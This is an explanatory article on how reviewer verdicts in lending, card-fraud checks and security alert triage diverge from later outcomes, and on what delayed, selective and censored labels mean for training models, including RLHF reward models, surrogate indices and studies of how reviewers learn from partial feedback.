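# Human review before the outcome is known: how the feedback degrades, and what that means for training AI

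## What does a reviewer's verdict measure, and when does the outcome arrive?

In human review, a person judges a case before an organisation acts on it. Lenders use it for loan applications, card companies for suspicious payments, and security teams for alerts from their monitoring software. These reviewers have to decide weeks or months before anyone learns whether the borrower repaid or the odd login was a break-in, and in many cases nobody ever finds out.

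A *verdict* is the judgment a reviewer records at the time of the decision, such as "approve", "refuse", "fraud" or "close". An *outcome* is what later happens, such as repayment, default, a disputed payment or a confirmed break-in. The *outcome delay* is the time from the decision until anyone can observe its outcome. Organisations routinely use verdicts to grade staff, tune software and train AI models. The *oversight signal* is the information in the verdicts that is useful for these purposes. Its quality depends on how closely verdicts track outcomes, which varies a good deal from job to job.

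### Three timelines

| Job | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records | When the truth appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving credit | Application, credit history, score | Approve or refuse | Months to two years later; never, after a refusal |
| Checking a flagged card payment | The payment, its risk score, the card's recent use, often the cardholder's own answer | Genuine or fraudulent | Often within ten days; sometimes weeks or months later |
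| Triaging a security alert | The alert, logs, the machines and accounts involved | Attack, false alarm or harmless activity | Days to many months after a break-in, if anyone finds it |

In lending, underwriting means deciding whether an applicant is creditworthy and should get the loan. This definition comes from *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a chapter of the manual for bank examiners published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator. The next chapter, *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, with wording from 2007), lists the usual evidence: how the applicant handled earlier credit, how much they owe now, whether they have been seeking more credit, and how long they have held their job and lived at their address. Software combines this evidence into a score, and the bank lends to applicants who score above a cut-off. Some banks also have a person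 review applications whose scores fall within a set band, so the human reviewer tends to get the hard cases.

Lenders have to define a loan's outcome before they can count it. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) summarises the European Banking Authority's guidelines, which treat a borrower as in default once a material payment is more than 90 days late, or on other signs of trouble such as bankruptcy or a write-off. *LendNova* (2026), which applies language models to credit risk, follows card accounts for 18 months and marks an account as bad if the lender wrote it off or the borrower fell 90 days behind. The FICO score, a widely used US credit score, ranks people by their risk of serious delinquency over the next 24 months. Under a 90-day rule, the first default appears three months after a missed payment, and a lender who wants the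 whole window waits 18 months or two years.

Card fraud moves faster, and automatic checks have about a tenth of a second to stop a payment in progress, according to Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*. Payments that pass get a risk score, and high scores raise alerts. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes how an investigator then opens the alert in a case-management tool, phones the cardholder, marks the payment "genuine" or "fraudulent", and returns that label to the detection system as feedback. This verdict is unusually good because the investigator, unlike an underwriter, can learn part of the outcome by calling someone: the cardholder generally knows whether they made the purchase.

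The weak point is coverage, since investigators can check only a few alerts a day. On the live system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, the card company blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Some frauds raised no suspicion until cardholders reported them, occasionally weeks later. Payment companies therefore often wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model, as Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*.

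In a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks, a junior analyst usually reads each alert first and either closes it or passes it up. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a Microsoft product that recommends such verdicts. Analysts at Microsoft's customers grade each incident, a bundle of related alerts, as a true positive, a false positive or a "benign positive", meaning informational. Across twelve regions, 19% of the grades were true positive, 35% false positive and 46% benign positive.

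A security analyst who closes an alert learns the outcome only if someone later discovers an intruder, since there is no cardholder to phone or repayment schedule to watch. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the incident-response company's investigations in 2025, reports that attackers were inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11. IBM's 2026 figures, reported in SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), are far longer, with a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. The two sources can differ because they cover different sets of cases, and because a few very long intrusions raise a mean more than a median. More importantly, both leave out break-ins that nobody has found, and both count from the break-in rather than from when the analyst closed the alert.

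### Why organisations learn from verdicts anyway

Speed is the obvious reason. Solozobov calls the wait for the true label a "blind period", during which nobody can measure a model's performance directly. Monitoring the model's inputs for unusual changes is a partial substitute. In Solozobov's tests on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial changes, this monitoring caught every shift that altered the inputs. It missed changes that left the inputs looking the same and altered only which payments were fraudulent, which is what fraudsters aim for when they imitate ordinary customers. An investigator who phones cardholders might notice these changes.

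A training set built from verdicts can also include everyone who applied for a loan, because a refused application has a verdict even though it will never have a repayment record. And reviewers may know things that never reach the database. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls these "intangibles", such as an impression from an interview that affected the loan officer's decision but isn't in the file. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using the experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes where the experts consistently decide alike.

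That proposal depends on consistent experts being right, but experts can agree on a mistake. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) cites a 1989 finding that loan officers at American Express in the UK were right less than half the time about which "borderline" applicants would default, while a decision tree, a simple statistical classifier, got 70% of them right. This evidence is second-hand and covers only the applicants who were hardest to call, so it does not show that loan officers are poor judges in general. The same paper also uses 690 credit card applications as training data, with the decision to grant or refuse the card as the label to predict.

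Security software relies on verdicts even more heavily. Microsoft's system retrains every week on customers' grades, which Freitas and Gharib call "ground-truth" labels, the machine-learning term for the answers a model should give. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, are more cautious about similar data. They describe their labels, which are analysts' daily decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts, as reflecting one company's assets and tolerance for risk, not universal truth. They tuned an AI triage agent on 100 past alerts in each of four scenarios, requiring a recall of 1.0, which meant the agent had to escalate every alert the analysts had escalated. On later alerts, recall stayed at 1.0 in three scenarios and fell to 0.807 in the fourth. These results show good agreement with the analysts, but the test would count an intrusion they had wrongly dismissed as a threat-free alert, and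 an agent that also dismissed it would be marked correct.

Developers make a similar substitution when they train AI chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ so that the scores predict the picks. In the standard version, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training on this score then adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make preferred answers more likely and unfavoured ones less likely (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations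 of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the model it started as (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The reward therefore comes from the raters' judgments, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. A rater comparing two pieces of financial advice normally picks one before anyone has followed either.

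### Four faults, and what waiting does to each

**The outcome is late.** A reviewer assesses a loan in month three, but the borrower won't default until month nine. Waiting solves this problem, but the evidence is out of date by the time it arrives.

**Some decisions prevent the outcome from being observed.** D'Amour met this problem while advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to test an AI system against its loan officers' past decisions. If an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right. But if the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. Such data have *selective labels*. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail: a court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.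 Waiting won't reveal the missing outcomes, so lenders try to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, using methods called reject inference.

Cases with no reported failure count as successes. A loan with no missed payment so far goes into the data as a good loan, even though the borrower may still miss one. Statisticians call such an outcome censored. In card fraud, a payment that raised no alert gets its true label only if the customer complains, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their statements. Waiting helps with the loan, because the repayment schedule eventually shows whether the borrower pays, but it helps much less when a customer never checks. Microsoft's system avoids one version of this mistake by dropping incidents that no analyst graded. This skews the data in a different way, as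 Freitas and Gharib acknowledge, because analysts do not grade all types of incident and the model learns only from the types they do.

**Knowing the outcome can bias a later review.** Someone who re-examines a loan approval after the borrower has defaulted may judge it more harshly because of the default (outcome bias) and overestimate how likely the default looked at the time (hindsight bias).

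### One thousand applicants

A hypothetical example shows how much verdicts and outcomes can differ. A thousand people apply to a lender for a loan, and the reviewer approves 700 and refuses 300. Of those approved, 35 (5%) will default, and of those refused, 60 (20%) would have defaulted if they had received the loan.

| | Repays, or would have | Defaults, or would have | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
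| Approved | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Refused | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

The lender never sees the split in the second row, and it sees the split in the first row only after a delay. Suppose it counts a loan as defaulted once a payment is 60 days late (under a 90-day rule, no defaults could have shown by month three). At month three, 14 of the 35 eventual defaults are visible. The other 686 loans look sound, including the 21 that will default later, so the book appears 98% good when the eventual figure is 95%.

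A model that copies the reviewer perfectly scores 100% when measured against the verdicts. Measured against the outcomes, it is right about 725 of the 1,000 applicants, or 72.5%. These are the 665 approved applicants who repay and the 60 refused applicants who would have defaulted. Of its 275 errors, 240 are refusals of people who would have repaid, and the lender will never be able to identify any of them from its records.

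The count alone is not enough to conclude that the reviewer refuses too many people, because the two kinds of error cost different amounts. Let $g$ be the profit on a loan that the borrower repays and $L$ the loss on a default. Lending to the 300 would have earned $240g$ and lost $60L$, so at a 20% default rate the refusals break even when $L=4g$. If a default costs more than four times the profit on a repaid loan, refusing the group was the better choice, even though four in five would have repaid.

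A model can match outcomes more often than a reviewer and still make less money. A model that approved everybody would be right 90.5% of the time, compared with the reviewer's 72.5%. But if a default costs ten times the profit $g$ on a good loan, that model loses the lender $45g$ over the thousand applicants ($905g$ earned, $950g$ lost), while the reviewer's decisions make $315g$. According to the FDIC, banks choose a cut-off score by balancing the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of extra bad loans.

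The average default rate for the whole refused group can still hide a mistake about the applicants near the cut-off. Suppose 100 of the 300 sat just below it and would have defaulted at a rate of 8%, and the other 200 at 26%, which again makes 60 defaults. With $L=10g$, lending to those 100 would have earned $92g$ and lost $80g$, so the reviewer was wrong to refuse them, even though refusing all 300 was better than approving them all. This calculation also counts only the lender's profit. D'Amour observes that a bad approval mostly hurts the lender, while a needless refusal mostly hurts the applicant, whose loss is left out here.

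### What a model trained on verdicts estimates

A model fitted to verdicts estimates the chance that a reviewer would approve an applicant with given characteristics, while a model fitted to outcomes estimates the chance that such an applicant would repay. Reviewers approved 70% of the thousand applicants, but 90.5% would have repaid if all had received loans.

More data gives a more precise estimate of whatever the labels record (here, approval). With 100 randomly chosen verdicts, the approval rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points; with 10,000, about 0.46. The gap between approval and repayment is 20.5 points in both cases. This error is harmful only if someone reads the model's output as a repayment forecast. The output is still useful as a rough ranking, since the applicants it favours default at 5% and those it turns down at 20%.

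Extra reviewers help in the same limited way. In one region of Microsoft's data, 81.1% of the triage model's misclassifications involved confusion between "benign positive" and one of the other two grades. Freitas and Gharib attribute this mainly to the lack of a standard definition, which leads analysts to grade inconsistently both between and within teams. Averaging over more analysts would smooth out the disagreement and yield the typical convention, whether or not that convention separates attacks from non-attacks. Conventions also change. Chen and colleagues describe a known sign of attack that analysts used to escalate but may now dismiss, because the company has since blocked it at the edge of its network. The right verdict on the same evidence has changed, so a model trained on the old verdicts is out of date no matter how many verdicts were used.

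In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish what a decision-maker cares about, $Y^*$, from the label in a dataset, $Y$, and use "bias" only for systematic differences between the two. The sources of bias they list include selective labels and error in measuring $Y^*$. In their lending example, $Y^*$ is creditworthiness and $Y$ is default, so a lender that trains on outcomes is also using a proxy, though usually a closer one than the reviewer's opinion. For example, a borrower who falls 95 days behind after losing a job, then repays in full, has defaulted under the European rule.

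## What does it cost to wait for the outcome?

A lender training a model on recent loans has to decide how to treat the unfinished ones. Counting them all as good makes the default rate look too low, as in the earlier example, where it was 2% at month three instead of 5%. Leaving them out makes it look too high. If 30 of the borrowers in that example had repaid in full by month three, the finished loans would be those 30 and the 14 visible defaults, a default rate of 32%. In *PaMIR*, a benchmark built from 19 public credit datasets, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) find this distortion in a common way of preparing data from the US online lender LendingClub. It keeps only finished loans, which over-represents early defaults and early repayments among the newest ones.

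The lender could instead wait until every loan has been repaid or has defaulted, but it would have fewer and older loans to learn from.

### Good, or not yet bad

Online advertisers have the same problem on a shorter timescale. They want to predict which clicks lead to a purchase, but the purchase can come up to a month after the ad. A click with no purchase so far may still lead to one, though this becomes less likely as time passes. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed fitting two models together, one for whether the purchase ever happens and one for how long it takes.

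For loans, let $p_i$ be the probability that loan $i$ ever defaults. Among loans that do default, suppose the delay follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda_i$, so that the average delay is $1/\lambda_i$. Both quantities can depend on the applicant's characteristics. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under given values of $p$ and $\lambda$, is

$$L=\prod_{\text{defaulted}} p_i\,\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i d_i}\;\times\prod_{\text{no default yet}}\left[(1-p_i)+p_i e^{-\lambda_i a_i}\right]$$

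A loan that defaulted after $d_i$ months contributes the chance that it was bad times the density of a default at that moment. A clean loan of age $a_i$ contributes the chance that it is good plus the chance that it is bad but has not defaulted yet. Fitting the model means finding the values that maximize $L$. Engineers then keep the model for $p$ and discard the delay model, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains.

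If defaults take six months on average, the share of eventual defaults visible by month $a$ is $1-e^{-a/6}$, or 39% at month 3 and 86% at month 12. If 5% of loans eventually default, a loan that is still clean at month 3 has a 3.1% chance of defaulting later, and one that is still clean at month 12 has a 0.7% chance.

Without this correction, a model can rate loans as safer just because they are newer. Suppose a lender made its branch loans a year ago and started lending through an app three months ago. Even if 5% of the loans in each group eventually default, the default rates so far would be 4.3% for the branches and 2.0% for the app.

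The correction is weakest early on, when the lender needs it most, because a low default rate with short delays looks like a higher rate with longer delays. After one month, a 5% default rate with a six-month average delay produces visible defaults on 0.8% of loans, and so does a 10% rate with a twelve-month delay. By month 12 the figures are 4.3% and 6.3%. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, had trouble fitting Chapelle's model to data from the advertising company Criteo, especially in the first two weeks, when few purchases had come in. They instead fit an ordinary model that treats outcomes that haven't appeared yet as "no", then correct for the share of events that should have appeared by now. For loans of the same age, this means dividing the observed default rate by the share of defaults expected to be visible, so 2.0% divided by 39% gives about 5%. On Criteo's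 data their method predicted better than Chapelle's and took two minutes instead of 42.

Both methods need the right delay distribution, and an exponential one fits loans poorly. Under a 90-day rule, no default can appear before month three. Defaulters also differ in when they default. *FSL-BDP* (2026), a credit-risk model that predicts the timing of defaults, separates early defaulters, who are predicted to default at 5.4 months on average, from late ones, who are predicted to default at 20.3 months. If each group's delays were exponential with those averages, the 18-month window in *LendNova* would catch 96% of the early group and 59% of the late group. Early defaults also cost the lender more, according to *FSL-BDP*, because those borrowers have repaid little of the principal.

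### How much silence is worth

Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, works out how many cases a learner needs when it stops waiting at the end of a window $W$. Let $q(W)$ be the share of cases whose labels arrive in time. A common rule of thumb treats 1,000 cases with $q=0.5$ as 500 labelled cases and ignores the rest. But silence can be evidence too, so Gaikwad defines the effective coverage

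$$\eta(W)=\frac{I(Z;Y\mid X)}{H(Y\mid X)}$$

Here $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) about the label $Y$ for a case with known characteristics $X$. $Z$ is what the learner has seen by the end of the window, including the absence of a label, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty $Z$ removes. An $\eta$ of 1 means the learner has all the information in the labels.

The Delay Complexity Dimension is $d/\eta(W)$, where $\eta(W)$ is the coverage and $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the learner's set of candidate rules is. Gaikwad proves that for the hardest problems with a given coverage, any learner needs a number of cases at least proportional to $d/(\eta(W)\varepsilon^2)$ to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's error rate. Halving the coverage therefore doubles this minimum.

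In the loan example, only 2% of loans have a definite label at month three, because only defaults are final by then. But $\eta$ is already 0.32, because each clean loan has become a little more likely to be good. At month 12, $\eta$ is 0.80.

A missing outcome can also increase uncertainty. Suppose a lender learns the outcome within the window for 80% of good loans, because those borrowers repay early, but for only 20% of bad ones. With a 5% default rate overall, $q$ is 0.77. Among the loans with known outcomes, 1.3% defaulted, while 17% of the unresolved ones will. The lender is therefore less sure about an unresolved loan than it was about a new one, and $\eta$ is only 0.46. If the delay is unrelated to the outcome, a missing outcome gives no information and $\eta$ equals $q$.

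In simulations, Gaikwad held $q$ at 0.5 and made silence more informative. The number of cases needed to get within one percentage point of the best error rate fell from 3,200 to 1,600, whereas a calculation based on $q$ alone predicts no change. However, the simulated learner knew the true delay distribution. Gaikwad's upper bounds, which describe how well a learner can do, similarly assume an oracle that supplies the exact probability of each label given the case's characteristics and whether the label has arrived. A lender would have to estimate this probability with a delay model. The upper bounds also depend on $q$ rather than $\eta$, and they match the lower bound only where $q$ and $\eta$ are close, as when good and bad cases are about equally common. In the loan example at month three, $\eta$ is 16 times $q$, and nobody has proved that a learner can use all that extra information.

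Gaikwad also tested models on real data, about 16 million Criteo clicks with delays of up to 30 days. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen click that led to a purchase above a randomly chosen click that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With short windows, a model that counted clicks with no purchase yet as "no purchase" scored about 0.02 lower than one trained on the final labels. The gap closed by the time the window reached 30 days.

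Losing two points of AUC is a small loss, but AUC measures only the order of the scores. If a lending model predicted a 2% default rate for every group whose true rate was 5%, and scaled down all other rates in proportion, it would have the same AUC as a model that predicted the true rates. A lender using it would set interest rates to cover less than half of the actual defaults.

### Choosing the window

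If a lender has made loans at a steady pace for 24 months, with the same 5% default rate and six-month average delay, then the longer it waits before using each loan, the fewer it can use.

| Minimum age before use | Defaults visible at that age | Effective coverage $\eta$ at that age | Loans old enough to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 0.32 | 88% |
| 6 months | 63% | 0.54 | 75% |
| 12 months | 86% | 0.80 | 50% |
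| 18 months | 95% | 0.91 | 25% |

Gaikwad proves that, when labels become more accurate with time and the collection period is fixed, a moderate wait can work better than using labels immediately. In a simulation of this trade-off, the excess error fell from 6.8 percentage points with no wait to almost zero at the best wait, then rose again as longer waits left fewer usable cases. The Criteo test could not show such a rise because the file contained a final label for every click, so waiting longer never reduced the amount of data.

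The loss of data matters most to a new lender. Liashkov and colleagues replayed each of their datasets as a stream of applications, training two simple models only on loans whose outcomes had arrived. With fewer than 100 outcomes, both models averaged an AUC of about 0.60. With 3,000 to 9,999, logistic regression averaged 0.72 and boosted decision trees averaged 0.77, although some datasets were too small to be included in these later averages. Cutting the delay from 1,000 applications to 250 raised overall AUC by 0.002, since a few hundred extra outcomes add little to several thousand.

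Waiting had almost no downside in that last result, but the benchmark stores the loans in random order because most of its sources have no dates. Later applicants are therefore no different, on average, from earlier ones. In a real market they may differ, and then the loans with complete labels come from people who applied under different conditions than current applicants.

Suppose the default rate among new borrowers has risen steadily over the past year, from 5% to 8%. A lender can estimate today's rate from 700 loans made twelve months ago or from 700 made three months ago, correcting in both cases for defaults that haven't shown up yet. The older loans give an estimate of 5%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and miss today's rate by three points. The newer loans give a noisier estimate of 7.25%, with a standard error of 1.6 points, but it is the better one if the lender is right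 about how long defaults take. If the lender assumes an average of six months and the true average is nine, the corrected estimate from the newer loans drops to 5.2% and loses most of its advantage.

Fraudsters deliberately change their methods, and fraud teams' labels can lag by a month. A tactic that lasts three weeks can therefore be over before the teams have complete data on it, and waiting longer cannot solve that problem.

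Many published tests don't account for this wait. BeyondArena, a general benchmark for models that work on tables of data, trains them on LendingClub loans issued before 2016 and tests them on loans issued in 2016. But a lender in January 2016 would not yet have known how its December 2015 loans turned out. A realistic test, as Liashkov and colleagues argue, needs a gap between the training and test periods as long as the loans take to mature.

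### Using an early measure instead

A lender that cannot wait for defaults might count missed payments in the first three months. Such a *surrogate outcome* stands in for the late one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several of them to estimate the long-term effect of a change, such as new repayment terms. The lender first uses old loans with known outcomes to estimate the surrogate index

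$$\mu(s,x)=E[Y\mid S=s,X=x]$$

which is the average late outcome $Y$ for borrowers with early record $s$ and characteristics $x$. It then assigns new borrowers at random to the old or new terms, calculates the index for each borrower from their early record, and compares the two groups' averages.

This gives the right answer if two conditions hold. The first, surrogacy, is that the new terms affect default only through the early record, so borrowers with the same record and characteristics default at the same rate under either set of terms. The second, comparability, is that the link between early record and default is the same in the old loans as in the new ones.

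Here is a hypothetical case where surrogacy fails. In the lender's old data, 10% of borrowers missed an early payment and 32% of those defaulted, compared with 2% of the rest, for an overall rate of 5%. The lender now offers very low payments for the first three months, and only 2% of borrowers miss one. The index predicts that defaults will fall to 2.6%. But once payments return to normal, the same borrowers can't afford them, and 5% of all borrowers default as before. Among borrowers who missed no early payment, the default rate has risen from 2% to about 4.4%.

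Hidden causes create a related problem. Missed payments may predict default in old data mainly because both result from a cash shortage that the lender does not record. A text-message reminder would then stop forgetful borrowers from missing payments without making anyone more able to pay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how unrecorded causes lead a surrogate index to overstate long-term effects. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, the early measure improves while the late outcome gets worse. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the index to data with such hidden causes.

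Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. The programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. An index built from the first quarter's data gave an estimate of 1.1 points, but with six quarters of data the estimate was 6.1. Assuming that the average effect over the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, nearly double the actual effect. The index therefore gave a close estimate more than seven years early, but it still needed a year and a half of data. Its accuracy depended heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same six quarters were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

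Online companies have more experience with early measures. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, who thought short-term effects rarely reverse later. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision at two weeks matched the one at two months 95% of the time. Reversals were more common for changes to pricing and content quality. When Facebook turned off some quality filters for a random group of users, the group was more active after one month but less active after two years.

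Companies also tend to stop obviously harmful experiments early, so they have less long-run evidence about harmful changes than about good ones. An early measure can also stop predicting the outcome once people aim at it. One participant gave the example of a team that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. A collections team with a target for first payments could make a lender's early-default measure unreliable in much the same way. The participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. None of this evidence comes from lending, where a two-month check would be far too short.

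Early measures can still be useful alongside some late outcomes. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study companies that compare customer-service systems using cheap scores from an AI judge. They prove that if the judge's bias differs between systems, no number of these scores can guarantee finding the best one. Their method therefore has the AI score every case, sends some cases to human experts, and uses the differences between expert and AI scores to correct the averages. It weights each difference by the inverse of the case's chance of being audited, so an audited case that had a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. On a set of support tickets, the method picked the best model in all 40 trials with 90% less spending on audits. Late audits added no cost and postponed the decision by at most the longest audit delay. However, the method treats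 the expert's judgment as the truth, so a lender using it would need to follow the sampled loans until they were repaid or defaulted.

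## Can reviewers become good judges if they rarely see results?

Correcting an AI judge with expert judgments works only if the experts judge well, and long experience doesn't guarantee that. A loan officer who has handled thousands of applications finds out late which approvals were mistakes, and never finds out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

### Confidence without skill

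In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people, including experts, trust their own judgment so much when research kept finding it poor. They looked at judgments that lead to an action, such as hiring someone, where the judge later checks the judgment against the result. A rejected applicant produces no result, so the judge can learn only from the accepted ones, who may do well for reasons unrelated to the judge's skill. Their later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), lists several such reasons: the base rate (the share of all cases that would succeed), the selection ratio (the share accepted), and treatment effects (changes that the decision itself causes).

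In the earlier example of a thousand loan applicants, the base rate of repayment is so high that any reviewer who approved 700 of them would see most of those loans repaid. Since 905 of the applicants would repay, a reviewer who approved 700 at random would see about 634 repay, or 90.5%. The actual reviewer saw 95%. Even the worst possible reviewer, who approved all 95 future defaulters, would see 605 of the 700 repay, or 86%.

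In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $s$ is the share approved and $r$ is the correlation between verdict and outcome, the success rate among approved cases is

$$b+r\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)(1-s)}{s}}$$

Random approvals have $r=0$, so the approved applicants repay at the base rate. The reviewer in the example has $r=0.23$, which adds 4.5 percentage points. The same correlation would add 12 points if only half the applicants would repay and the reviewer approved half, so skill is harder to notice when nearly everyone repays.

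To recognise 95% as better than chance, the reviewer would have to know that the base rate is 90.5%, and they can't learn that from the lender's records. Luck also makes it harder to tell a skilled reviewer from a random one. Over 50 finished loans, the skilled reviewer should expect two or three defaults and the random one about five, but 13% of random reviewers would have two or fewer.

Experience can make this worse. Einhorn and Hogarth point to experiments in which people remembered how many times something had happened rather than what proportion of the time it happened. A random reviewer has seen about 80 more repayments than defaults after 100 finished loans, and about 800 more after 1,000. Someone who goes by these totals will feel more and more successful without having improved.

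Their 1978 model also weights each piece of feedback by its importance, which can lower the reviewer's confidence rather than raise it. If a default matters ten times as much to the reviewer as a repayment, the random reviewer's 95 defaults outweigh the 905 repayments, and confidence should fall. That won't happen if another department handles the bad loans and the reviewer never hears about them.

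Treatment effects can make a worthless judgment look accurate. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter who gives better service to customers he expects to tip well. If good service brings bigger tips, his predictions come true whether or not he can tell who tips well. A lender could make the same mistake with interest rates. Suppose a reviewer takes 700 randomly approved borrowers, labels half of them "strong" and half "weak" at random, and charges the weak group more. If the higher payments push the weak group's default rate to 12%, while the strong group's is 7%, the labels will seem accurate even though the interest rate caused the whole difference.

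The waiter could find out by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well. But if his judgment is sound, the experiment will cost him tips. A lender that wants to test its refusals also has to risk money, by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse.

### Learning only from accepted cases

Einhorn and Hogarth's simulations produced overconfidence under a wide range of conditions, but they don't show how real people respond to missing results. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) tested this with a computer task in which people predicted whether companies would make a profit. *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes the design. People saw four facts about each company, such as its number of staff, each scored from 0 to 10. The facts contributed to profit with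 weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and half of the companies were profitable.

Of the 64 participants, half practised on 120 companies and learned the result every time. The other half practised on 240 but learned the results only for companies they selected. Everyone then judged 60 more companies without feedback. The group with full feedback selected 52% of these, and the group with selective feedback selected 33%.

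Even so, Elwin and colleagues report that selective feedback did not impair performance. A stricter reviewer can be almost as accurate because they refuse more good applicants but accept fewer bad ones. Suppose there are 100 applicants, half of them good, and the reviewer's impressions of the good and bad ones form two overlapping bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. With the best cut-off, the reviewer accepts 50 people and makes about 31 errors, split evenly between accepting bad applicants and refusing good ones. With a stricter cut-off, the reviewer accepts 33 people and makes about 33 errors, accepting 8 bad applicants and refusing 25 good ones. Accuracy falls by only two percentage points, but the reviewer refuses ten more good applicants.

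The selective group also had twice as many practice cases. At an acceptance rate between a third and a half, its 240 cases gave 80 to 120 results, at most about as many as the other group had. The experiment therefore suggests that people can learn well from selected results if they get enough of them, but it doesn't show that missing results don't hinder learning.

Elwin and colleagues proposed that the strictness comes from *constructivist coding*, in which people who see no result fill in the one they expected. A reviewer who refuses an applicant as a bad risk would then remember that person as a bad risk, making the whole pool of applicants look worse. A model built on this idea predicted selection rates of 48% and 34% for the two groups, close to the actual 52% and 33%.

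Ghaffarzadegan simulated how this could push up a reviewer's standards. In the simulation, a reviewer accepts any case that scores above a cut-off $c$. After an error on a case with score $x$, the cut-off moves by

$$\Delta c=\frac{x-c}{\tau}$$

where a larger $\tau$ means slower learning. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 20, accepting a bad applicant who scored 1.5 raises the cut-off by 0.05. Refusing a good applicant who scored −0.5 should lower it by the same amount. But a reviewer who assumes that every refusal was correct never makes this second correction, so the cut-off only goes up. For a loan officer, each default is a reason to be stricter, and no result ever gives a reason to be more lenient.

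Many combinations of skill, learning speed and confidence reproduced the 33% selection rate, so Ghaffarzadegan could not establish that people treat all their refusals as correct. But in every combination that reproduced this rate, the simulated reviewer underestimated how many refusals were wrong.

### Rare targets and wrong beliefs

Half of the companies in that experiment were profitable, whereas most borrowers repay and most security alerts are harmless. *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) compared base rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. After 300 practice cases, people who got feedback only on accepted cases performed slightly worse than people with full feedback. When the base rate was 50% or 80%, they accepted fewer cases than the full-feedback group. At 20%, they eventually accepted about as many, but took longer to reach that level.

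In *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback* (Holzworth, Stewart and Mumpower, 2018), the same researchers studied a task closer to fraud and security work. Participants screened passengers, and those with selective feedback found out whether a passenger was a threat only if they searched that person. Full feedback again led to slightly better decisions, and making the task more uncertain hurt every measure of performance. When only 10% of passengers were threats, people with selective feedback searched more passengers than people with full feedback did.

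That last result is hard to reconcile with constructivist coding, since someone who assumes that every unsearched passenger was harmless should search fewer people. Holzworth and colleagues describe the participants' strategy as more exploratory and doubt that a single explanation covers all the base rates. Perhaps people search more when threats are rare because they would otherwise see too few to learn from. A security analyst with a long queue has less freedom to do this, because each extra investigation takes time away from other alerts.

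People also start a job with some wrong beliefs. In *Living and Learning*, Elwin (2013) ran two experiments with a recruitment task and found that incorrect beliefs survived when participants tried to perform well. They hired few applicants, and the ones they hired seemed to confirm what they already thought. When the task emphasised learning, participants hired more people, saw a more representative sample and revised their beliefs. Participants who hired fewer people also came to believe that fewer applicants were suitable, as constructivist coding predicts.

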